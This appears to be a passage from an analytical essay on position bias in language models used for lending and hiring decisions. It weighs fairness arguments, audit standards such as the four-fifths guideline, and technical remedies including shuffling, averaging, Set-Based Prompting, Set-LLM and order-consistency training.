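Position in a list is not a sensitive attribute, so a bank whose model favours the first applicant doesn't discriminate in the usual sense. The philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman go further, arguing in a 2022 paper on automated decisions that an isolated arbitrary decision usually doesn't wrong anyone. A lender that chooses borrowers poorly mainly harms its own interests, and an applicant has no right to have the lender pursue those interests well.

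They say much the same about treating like cases alike. If the bank approves Tom and rejects Ana, who is just as creditworthy, its method is less accurate than it could be. That is frustrating for Ana, but in their view it isn't a moral wrong. If they are right, the argument's first premise does not hold for a single private lender.

Creel and Hellman allow exceptions, for instance where applicants rely on criteria that an employer has announced. A promise of "bias-free evaluations" may give applicants a claim they would not otherwise have. The main exception is for a method that many employers use, because it can shut one person out of a large part of the job market. Harm on that scale needs a justification, which an arbitrary method lacks.

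Whether an order effect builds up in this way depends on how employers arrange their lists. Suppose someone called Young applies to ten employers, each of which compares Young with one equally good candidate. If all ten use alphabetical order and Young always comes second, the chance of losing every time is

$$0.572^{10} \approx 0.4\%, \qquad \text{or} \qquad 0.928^{10} \approx 47\%,$$

for a model that picks the first candidate 57.2% or 92.8% of the time. These figures treat the ten results as independent. If each employer draws the order at random, the chance is $0.5^{10}$, or 0.1%, with either model.

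Making the model invariant would not necessarily help Young. An invariant model that slightly favors the rivals' CVs could reject Young all ten times, while an order-sensitive model given randomly ordered lists would spread the rejections among the candidates. Creel and Hellman recommend adding randomness to automated decisions by choosing at random among several equally good models. Their concern about scale is therefore a reason to avoid alphabetical lists, but it doesn't support invariance itself.

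In practice, a shared screening system can keep failing the same person. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) analysed about 4 million applications that a single vendor, pymetrics, had screened for 156 employers. Of the applicants who tried for ten positions, 4% got a negative recommendation for all ten, more than chance would predict. In data from an earlier experiment with 108 large companies that had no common vendor, the share of applicants rejected by every company they applied to was close to chance. Order played no part in the pymetrics rejections, because pymetrics scored each applicant's performance in online games and didn't compare applicants in a list.

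In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) doubt that this makes a shared system worse. With a fixed number of jobs, the same number of people end up without one whether or not employers share an algorithm. If the first employer hires someone else, Ana may be the next employer's top choice. Hedden and Raghavan also doubt that the same people would lose year after year, because a decent algorithm responds to new qualifications and recent performance.

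The point about numbers applies to order effects too, since position bias changes who gets a job, not how many jobs there are. The point about changing qualifications is less reassuring, because Young's surname will still come near the end of the list however much experience Young gains. Hedden and Raghavan's case is strongest when nobody knows whom the algorithms disadvantage, but anyone can work that out if the list is alphabetical and the algorithms are known to favor the first candidate.

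### Ties and unequal claims

Yin and colleagues regarded position as a relatively harmless way to break a tie. Whether it is fair depends on how the bank ordered the applicants. Hedden and Raghavan discuss the philosopher John Broome's view that when people have equal claims to something indivisible, fairness requires giving them equal chances of getting it. Breaking a tie in favour of the first applicant meets this requirement if the order was random, but not if it was alphabetical.

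Broome also thinks that people with unequal claims should have chances in proportion to the strength of their claims. Hedden and Raghavan are unconvinced, and suggest that fairness may just require giving the good to whoever has the strongest claim. When one claim is much stronger, both views favor choosing the person who has it over letting a random order decide. Suppose Ana's claim is nine times as strong as Tom's, so that Broome's ideal chances are 0.9 and 0.1. If a model always picks the first person listed and the order is random, each has a chance of 0.5, which is 0.4 away from the ideal. Always choosing Ana gives chances of 1 and 0, which are each 0.1 away.

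The two views disagree about near-ties. If the strengths of the applicants' claims are 5.1 and 5, proportional chances are 50.5% and 49.5%. Assigning positions at random and letting position decide gives each applicant a 50% chance, which is within half a percentage point of those figures. On the rival view, Ana should always get the loan because her claim is stronger, but this procedure denies it to her half the time. Someone who defends position as a tie-breaker therefore has to say how close two applicants must be to count as tied. The effect of position won't be limited to those cases automatically, since Yin and colleagues found cases in which position overrode a real preference.

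### Invariant models can still be unfair

Order invariance doesn't guarantee that a model is fair. An order-invariant model can still apply a constant penalty for being Brazilian, as noted earlier, or even approve each applicant with 50% probability without reading the applications. Dwork and colleagues note that giving everyone the same distribution over outcomes always meets their condition, which is why they combine it with a measure of how well the decisions serve the decision-maker.

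This objection shows that order invariance is not enough for fairness, though it may still be necessary. A strong position bias can hide a preference between men and women, as it may have done when GPT-4o-mini compared weak CVs, so an employer that fixes an order effect should then test again for demographic bias.

### When order becomes a group matter

An arbitrary order effect becomes discriminatory if one group tends to get the better places. An alphabetical list could have this effect if one group's surnames tend to begin with earlier letters, and so could a list sorted by application date if one group hears about jobs sooner.

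Suppose every pair contains one person from group A and one equally good person from group B. Let $s$ be the share of pairs in which A's member has the favoured place, and $a$ the probability that the person in that place wins. Group A's selection rate is

$$r_A = sa + (1-s)(1-a) = \tfrac{1}{2} + 2\left(s - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\left(a - \tfrac{1}{2}\right),$$

and group B's is $1 - r_A$. There is no gap if either $s$ or $a$ is one half. A group disparity therefore requires both a position bias and an uneven allocation of places.

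The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal law on job discrimination, has a rough standard for how large a gap in selection rates should prompt scrutiny. Its four-fifths guideline, as Bommasani and colleagues describe it, divides a group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. A ratio below 0.8 counts as adverse impact if the difference is also statistically significant.

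The table assumes that group A has the favoured place in 60% of pairs. The last column gives the share at which the ratio would reach 0.8.

| Favoured place wins | Group A selected | Group B selected | Ratio | Share of favoured places needed for a ratio of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57.2% (Rozado's favourable decisions) | 51.4% | 48.6% | 0.94 | 88.6% |
| 63.5% (Rozado's CV study) | 52.7% | 47.3% | 0.90 | 70.6% |
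| 92.8% (GPT-4o-mini in Yin and colleagues' tests) | 58.6% | 41.4% | 0.71 | 56.5% |

With a 57.2% advantage, the guideline would indicate a problem only if one group had almost all the favoured places, but with a 92.8% advantage a modest imbalance is enough, even though the model's choices don't depend on anyone's group.

The 92.8% case is close to the worst possible. GPT-4o-mini favoured first place for excellent CVs and second place for weaker ones, so a group that came first in 60% of all pairs would gain in some and lose in others. Comparisons within the same group also narrow the gap. If the two groups are the same size and the employer pairs people at random, about half of each person's comparisons are with someone from their own group, where the average chance of winning is 50%. The groups' overall win rates are then 54.3% and 45.7%, a ratio of 0.84, which is above the threshold.

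An auditor also needs enough data. In the 92.8% case, it takes about 132 pairs to test whether group A wins more than half of them. The usual test for two separate proportions would find a significant difference after about 66 pairs, but that test is for independent rates, and these aren't independent because one person's win is the other's loss.

### What audit rules test

An impact ratio is based on actual outcomes, and each applicant's outcome comes from only one order. Suppose a model always picks the first applicant and both groups come first equally often. The ratio is then 1, and the system passes even though it ignores merit. If the ratio is 0.71, the audit shows a disparity but not that the order caused it.

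Bommasani and colleagues review the rules that apply to hiring algorithms as of May 2026, and none of the tests they describe involves reordering anything. New York City's Local Law 144 requires an audit based on impact ratios. The European Union's AI Act classifies systems that filter applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk and imposes compliance duties on them. A provider could choose to include an order test in its risk management without a rule requiring one.

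How auditors combine data can also hide order effects. New York's official example appears to merge the results of several employers. Suppose group A has the favoured place in 60% of pairs for one job, and group B has it in 60% of pairs for another. With the 92.8% advantage, each job has a ratio of 0.71, but if the jobs are the same size, their combined ratio is 1. Bommasani and colleagues found a real disparity hidden this way. Across all jobs, the vendor recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, but 10.6% of jobs showed adverse impact against Black applicants when examined separately.

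The guideline has limited legal weight because adverse impact can be enough to start an investigation but doesn't establish that the employer broke the law. Bommasani and colleagues note that a 2025 executive order has put liability based on adverse impact under scrutiny in the United States, and that the consequences are unclear.

An order audit could follow their method. They had the vendor run 495 of its models on a sample of 939 applicants, most of whom had applied for only one or two jobs, to learn what would have happened if those applicants had applied everywhere. An auditor with similar access to a language model could rerun past comparisons with the applicants in other orders. The auditor would also need to repeat each order several times to measure how much the results vary by chance, because a language model, unlike the vendor's models, might not always give the same person the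 same score.

### The version that survives

Requiring a model to give exactly equal probabilities in every order is too strict. Standard transformers almost never meet this requirement, and a difference of 0.001 in Ana's chance of a loan gives her little reason to complain. The requirement should also apply to the whole decision procedure rather than to the model, because a procedure can give equal applicants equal chances even if its model is order-sensitive, and can fail to do so with an invariant model if other software breaks ties by list order.

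A requirement on the whole procedure is easier to defend. When order is irrelevant to an important decision, equally qualified people should have the same chance of each outcome, taking into account how the decision-maker assigns their places in the order. This requirement follows from Dwork and colleagues' condition without extending it to prompts, and it resembles what the California court required for ballots. It permits a random order but rules out an alphabetical one when the model favours a position. Creel and Hellman would still deny that a single employer wrongs anyone by violating it, but their objection is much weaker when many employers favour the same people or when the favoured places go mostly to one group.

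Equal chances don't protect a stronger applicant from losing to a weaker one through an unlucky draw. Limiting the size of the order effect does, and the bank can set the limit by comparing the effect with differences it considers relevant, such as income. Suppose an extra €100 a month in income raises an applicant's chance of approval by 2 points. Reordering Ana's statements changed her chance by 21 points, as much as about €1,050 a month would. The bank would struggle to justify that to her even if it had drawn the order by lot. An order effect of half a point would be equivalent to only €25 a month, which is probably less than the bank's uncertainty about her income.

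## Ways to make outputs independent of order, and their costs

A bank that finds an order effect in its loan decisions can change the prompt, run the model several times, or change the model. The easiest option is to tell the model to ignore the order, but this barely helps. Chu and colleagues added "please do not consider the order of text when answering" to the prompts of a small fine-tuned model, Llama-3.2-3B. Across five tasks, its accuracy and Consistency Rate each changed by less than 0.4 points.

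Reasoning before answering helps more. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found that models with extended reasoning, such as DeepSeek-V3.2 in its thinking mode, are "almost immune" to position bias. But a model without position bias can still change its answers when the order changes, and extra reasoning did not stop Gemini 3.1 Pro from doing so on hard medical questions. The remedies below offer firmer guarantees, but not always the ones an applicant would want.

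### A fixed order

Software can sort the contents of a prompt before the model reads them. If two clerks type the statements in Ana's loan application in different orders, sorting produces the same prompt from both, so her chance of approval is the same. This works with any model and requires almost no extra computation.

But sorting leaves the model's position bias in place, so the same applicants will benefit every time. If the model favours the first applicant, Young will always be at a disadvantage in an alphabetical list. The order of fields matters too, since it changed the gap between Brazilian and Irish Ana in the earlier example. A bank could try several field orders and keep one with a small gap, but it would have to repeat the test whenever it changed models.

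Searching for the most accurate order has achieved little. Chu and colleagues tried two search methods on Llama-3.2-3B, and neither raised accuracy by more than 0.6 points on any task. Placing the relevant document first added 3.8 points on one set of questions. But this requires knowing in advance which document is relevant, just as ordering loan applicants this way would require knowing who should get the loan.

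### Scoring people one at a time

Scoring each applicant separately keeps Tom's position from affecting Ana's score. The order of the fields in her own application can still affect it, and list order still matters when the software uses it to break ties. The bank also has to run the model once per applicant, and the model has to apply the same standard each time without the other applicants for comparison.

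*Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (Liu, Go and colleagues, 2026) compared eight remedies on one small model, which returns probabilities for a list of options instead of writing text. One remedy, separate encoding, processes each option alone, and it lowered average accuracy on seven sets of questions from 67.9% to 60.5%. This drop overstates how much accuracy would be lost by scoring applicants one at a time, because separate encoding also processes each option without the question, whereas a model that scored Ana alone would still read the bank's question. Accuracy fell especially far on questions of the form "which is NOT", from 68.0% to 44.4%.

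Single scoring is also the remedy with the most evidence on demographic differences, but that evidence is mixed, since Rozado's results differ from those of Tan and colleagues.

### Random shuffling

The bank can instead draw the order at random for each decision, with every order equally likely. The chance of an outcome $y$, such as "Ana gets the loan", is then the average over all orders:

$$\bar P(y) = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi} P(y \mid q_\pi).$$

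Starting from a different order only rearranges the terms of this sum. The distribution of outcomes is therefore exactly the same for every starting order, even if the model is very sensitive to order, and each decision takes only one run.

This guarantee applies to Ana's chance before the draw. In the earlier example with three statements, that chance is 0.54, but the software may still draw the order that gives her 0.41. Yin and colleagues object that shuffling merely randomises who benefits from the bias.

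The bank should also record each draw and forbid repeats. Otherwise, a clerk who prefers Tom could redraw the order after an unwelcome result. If the model always picks the first applicant, one redraw raises Tom's chance from a half to three quarters.

Shuffling prevents one group from getting the better positions more often, except by chance. It doesn't remove a preference for the group itself, such as the slight preference for women that remained in Yin and colleagues' counterbalanced tests.

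### Averaging over orders

Averaging reduces the role of chance in shuffling. The bank runs the model on several orders, averages each applicant's probabilities or scores, and picks the applicant with the highest average. If it uses every possible order, the applicants' original order does not affect the result, apart from sampling noise. That takes one run per order, which is practical for two or three applicants but not for ten, who can be ordered in over 3.6 million ways.

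In practice, a bank with a long list would have to use a sample of orders. Liu and colleagues measured what this achieves:

| Orders averaged | Average accuracy | Points lost if the answer must be right in every tested order | Questions per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.9% | 10.4 | 41.8 |
| 2 | 68.3% | 7.0 | 23.7 |
| 4 | 68.5% | 5.0 | 14.0 |
| 8 | 68.7% | 3.5 | 8.5 |

The speeds come from questions with ten options. Each doubling of the work removes less of the order effect than the one before. Longer lists are also harder to stabilise. With eight orders, the loss on one task was 0.1 points for four options and 2.8 points for sixty.

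Rotation needs only *n* runs. If the software sorts the list before rotating it, the result no longer depends on the order in which the applications arrived. But most neighbours stay together in each rotation, so some of the order effect remains. On the ten-option questions, ten rotations left a loss of 8.7 points, compared with 7.8 for eight random orders.

Another method scores each option separately, makes a shortlist and rotates only the shortlisted options. It eliminated the loss in Liu and colleagues' tests and averaged 68.5% accuracy, but it processed 14 to 32 times as many tokens as a single run.

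An alternative that takes less computation is to estimate the model's general preference for each position once and subtract it from every answer. This raised the loss from 10.4 to 12.5 points. Liu and colleagues conclude that most of the order effect in their model is specific to each question, which no general correction can remove.

### When averaging picks the wrong person

Averaging scores across both orders can favour the worse applicant if coming first helps some people more than others. In a hypothetical example, Tom would score 5 and Ana 5.1 without any order effect, but coming first adds 0.4 to Tom's score and only 0.1 to Ana's. Tom's average is then 5.2 and Ana's is 5.15.

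| | Tom's score | Ana's score | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom first | 5.4 | 5.1 | Tom |
| Ana first | 5.0 | 5.2 | Ana |
| Average | 5.2 | 5.15 | Tom |

Ana is the better applicant, but Tom has the higher average. Each person's average equals their value plus half their bonus, so the worse applicant wins whenever their bonus is larger by more than twice the difference in value. Here the bonuses differ by 0.3 and the values by 0.1. If both had the same bonus, Ana would win.

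Yin and colleagues warn of a different failure, which occurs even with equal bonuses. If the bank averages the model's choices instead of its scores, a strong position bias gives Ana and Tom one win each, so they tie even though the model rates Ana higher. Their higher-temperature test can reveal this preference, but it assumes that both applicants get the same bonus, so it would wrongly favour Tom in the example above.

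A tie is the right result if the model has no preference. *Utility Engineering* (2025) found that averaging both orders made many models' choices fit a consistent scale of values much better. It interprets a model that picks whichever option is labeled "A" in both orders as indifferent between the two options. Indifference can't explain every case, because Yin and colleagues found preferences that order had hidden.

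Averaging can also make a model consistently wrong. *Bits or permutations* (2026) describes a study of 41 model versions in which averaging each order with its reversal lowered the flip rate. Part of such a drop can come from a model settling on the same wrong option regardless of order.

Tan and colleagues found demographic gaps in CV comparisons even after averaging results across both orders, but they did not report results without averaging, so its effect on the gaps is unknown.

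### Changing the mask and the position numbers

The remedies so far work around a model's sensitivity to order. Set-Based Prompting, which McIlroy-Young and colleagues introduced in 2024, removes both sources of order information, the causal mask and the positional encoding, but only between items in a set. It needs no training but requires access to the model's internal calculations, which providers of closed models don't normally give.

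Take a prompt that consists of "Choose", the descriptions "Ana nurse" and "Tom Irish electrician", and "Answer", with each word as one token:

| Token | Usual position, Ana first | Usual position, Tom first | Position in Set-Based Prompting | Can attend to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose | 1 | 1 | 1 | Choose |
| Ana | 2 | 5 | 2 | Choose, Ana |
| nurse | 3 | 6 | 3 | Choose, Ana, nurse |
| Tom | 4 | 2 | 2 | Choose, Tom |
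| Irish | 5 | 3 | 3 | Choose, Tom, Irish |
| electrician | 6 | 4 | 4 | Choose, Tom, Irish, electrician |
| Answer | 7 | 7 | 5 | Everything |

Both descriptions start at position 2, and neither can attend to the other. The word order within each description stays intact.

The proof covers tokens before, inside and after the set. "Choose" can't attend to either description, so their order doesn't affect it. A token inside Ana's description attends only to "Choose" and to earlier tokens in that description, whose position numbers never change. "Answer" attends to everything, but attention is a weighted sum, and its terms are the same in both orders. Each token therefore leaves the first layer with the same vector in either order, and the same reasoning applies to each later layer.

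McIlroy-Young and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models. On a set of common-sense questions, accuracy with the method was within the range set by the original and reversed orders for every model except Llama 3 8B Instruct. They also ran some models on all 24 orders of the options in a broad knowledge test, where the method did at least as well as the middle half of the orders for Llama 2 but as badly as the worst order for Llama 3.

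The losses likely have two causes. The model can't use one option to interpret another, and several tokens share a position number, which never happened in training. When a model had to find a fact among ten documents, processing them in a few parallel groups seemed to work best, although the order within each group then matters again.

The guarantee also depends on how the bank writes the prompt. Numbering the applicants "1" and "2" reintroduces an order. A bank that wants both the applicants and their attributes to be order-free would need nested sets. McIlroy-Young and colleagues think this is possible, but they tested only one set per prompt. The bank could instead list the attributes in a fixed order.

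Yoon and colleagues introduced RoToR in 2025 to keep position numbers closer to those used in the model's training. It sorts the items by a fixed rule and arranges them in a circle, so that each item in turn comes last and can attend to all the others. It also needs no extra training. Because order affects the meaning of some prompts, an additional step chooses between the model's ordinary answer and its order-independent one.

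### Training a model to read sets

Training can accustom a model to the altered format. Brown and McIlroy (2025), in *Order Independence With Finetuning*, fine-tuned two versions of Llama 2 7B on prompts in the format of Set-Based Prompting. Ordinary training, which only raises the probability of the right answer, lowered accuracy. A loss that compares the answers raised it:

$$L = \max\big(0,\; m - (p - n)\big).$$

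Here $p$ is the average log-probability per token of the right answer, $n$ is that of the most likely wrong answer, and $m$ is the target margin between them. If $m$ is 0.5, $p$ is −1.0 and $n$ is −1.2, the right answer leads by 0.2 and the loss is 0.3. The loss falls to zero once the lead reaches 0.5.

After this training, both models did better on unseen common-sense questions than the untrained models did, even when Brown and McIlroy counted an untrained model's answer as right if either of two orders produced it. The trained models' scores on the knowledge test are weaker evidence, because the training used the same questions. The base model's general language ability barely changed.

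Set-LLM, which Egressy and Stühmer presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, changes the model in four steps:

1. It removes the usual position numbers.
2. It removes the causal mask from the prompt, so that tokens can attend in both directions.
3. It adds position numbers that restart for each item in a set.
4. It blocks attention between different items in the same set.

Unlike in Set-Based Prompting, the shared instructions can attend to all the items, and each item can attend to them. From the second layer on, information about Tom can therefore reach Ana's description through the instructions. The model's answer still does not depend on the order of the applicants, because reordering them reorders their vectors in every layer without changing them, and the answer draws on the vectors as an unordered collection.

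Egressy and Stühmer compared Set-LLM with a majority vote over different orders, using the same training for both. On the science quiz described earlier, the small model Gemma 2B averaged 56.3% in its ordinary form but answered only 26.9% of questions correctly in every order. A vote over all 24 orders scored about 60%, while Set-LLM scored 65.0% in a single run. Across five models and four sets of questions, Set-LLM beat the ordinary model's average in 18 of 20 cases and the majority vote in 16.

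With this method, each model needed one to four hours of training per set of questions on one powerful processor, and exact invariance required slower 32-bit arithmetic. The paper nonetheless describes the method as a gain without a trade-off. All the tests were multiple-choice.

The newest evidence, from November 2026, also favours this approach. Liu and colleagues tested tree attention, which processes each option with the question but separately from the other options. Without extra training, it eliminated the order effect and lowered average accuracy from 67.9% to 66.8%. A model trained with it from the start scored 67.9%, the same as the ordinary model. With tree attention, the model was about as fast as the ordinary one on short questions, but it typically took 598 milliseconds instead of 413 to respond to a long text.

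On these tasks, blocking attention between the options did not hurt performance once the model had been trained that way. Comparing people may be harder. A quiz option is right or wrong regardless of the other options, but a bank may want to know whether Ana's six years in one job outweigh Tom's higher income. The model can still compare the two when it answers, because the final token attends to both.

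### Training on reordered copies

A simpler method leaves the model's design unchanged and trains it on each example in several orders. Chu and colleagues tested this with eight orders per example. In one task, each question came after four solved problems, all from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. Shuffling the solved problems during training raised Llama-3.2-3B's Consistency Rate from 56.85% to 58.99% but lowered its accuracy from 22.81% to 14.43%.

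The training treats each order as a separate example and never compares the answers, so it does not directly reward agreement between orders. The model also sees the same content many more times, which can lead it to memorise the examples. On questions about short documents, Llama's accuracy fell from 73.7% to 58.1%, and its consistency also fell.

Liu and colleagues separated the effect of new orders from that of repetition. When an answer had to be right in every tested order, the ordinary model lost 10.4 points. A model trained for four passes through the data in a fixed order lost 14.2, and one trained for four passes with a new order each time lost 9.5. New orders helped, but repetition offset most of the benefit. Accuracy on unfamiliar sets of questions also fell, from 59.5% to 57.1%.

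### Rewarding correct answers across orders

Chu and colleagues therefore developed a method based on reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training makes the better ones more likely. They presented it at ACL, a conference on computational linguistics, in July 2026. The model answers each question in eight orders and gets a reward $R$ of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Let $\bar R_q$ be the average reward for that question and $\bar R$ the average over all questions in the batch. The training signal for an answer, before a final rescaling, is

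$$A = \alpha(\bar R_q - \bar R) + (1-\alpha)(R - \bar R_q).$$

The first term favours questions that the model gets right in most orders, and the second favours right answers over wrong ones to the same question. A model gains nothing by giving the same wrong answer eight times.

Suppose the model is right in six of eight orders on question 1 and in two of eight on question 2, so the batch average is 0.5:

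| Answer | Signal at α = 0.5 | Signal at α = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Right, question 1 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Right, question 2 | +0.25 | +0.05 |
| Wrong, question 1 | −0.25 | −0.05 |
| Wrong, question 2 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

Chu and colleagues used α = 0.5 in their main experiments. At that value the question's own average cancels out, leaving

$$A = \tfrac{1}{2}(R - \bar R).$$

A right answer then receives the same signal whether or not the model is usually right on that question. The method still encourages stability, but only because being right in every order earns the most reward. GRPO, a standard method, compares answers only with others to the same question, so if all eight answers to a question are right, they give no signal. Here they still give a positive signal unless every answer in the batch is right.

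Chu and colleagues tested three small models on five tasks. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy rose in all 15 cases, by 0.05 to 3.8 points. Consistency rose in 14, but by less than one point in nine of them. The largest gain in consistency was on trivia questions with documents, where Llama-3.2-3B rose from 81.2% to 84.7%, while its accuracy rose from 58.7% to 62.5%. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 22.85% to 23.19% and consistency from 56.78% to 58.47%, so much of the model's instability remained.

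A higher α gives consistency more weight. On the trivia questions, raising it from 0.5 to 0.7 increased consistency by another 2.1 points but lowered accuracy by 1.3. Training took about four times as long as ordinary fine-tuning, though the finished model runs at the same speed. Unlike the changes to the mask, this training does not guarantee that the output for any particular prompt will be independent of order.

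### Effects on demographic differences

The papers on Set-Based Prompting, its fine-tuned version, Set-LLM, tree attention and Chu and colleagues' method report no demographic tests in their main text. Brown and McIlroy illustrate the problem with a choice between three CVs but tested their models on quiz questions.

A model whose outputs don't depend on order can still be biased, and removing an order effect could widen a gap between groups. Suppose a model scores a woman's CV 5.1 and a man's identical CV 5, only because of the names, and adds 0.2 to whichever comes first. In random order, each wins half the time. Without the bonus, the woman wins every time, because the small name bias now decides the result. If the bias came instead from listing one group first more often, removing the order effect would remove it.

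An employer can test whether a remedy changes the share of women chosen by running pairs of CVs with the names swapped, once with the ordinary model and a random order and once with the remedy. With 1,600 comparisons in each condition, the standard error of the difference in that share is at most about 1.8 percentage points if the comparisons are independent, so a change from 57% to 62% would be clearly detectable.
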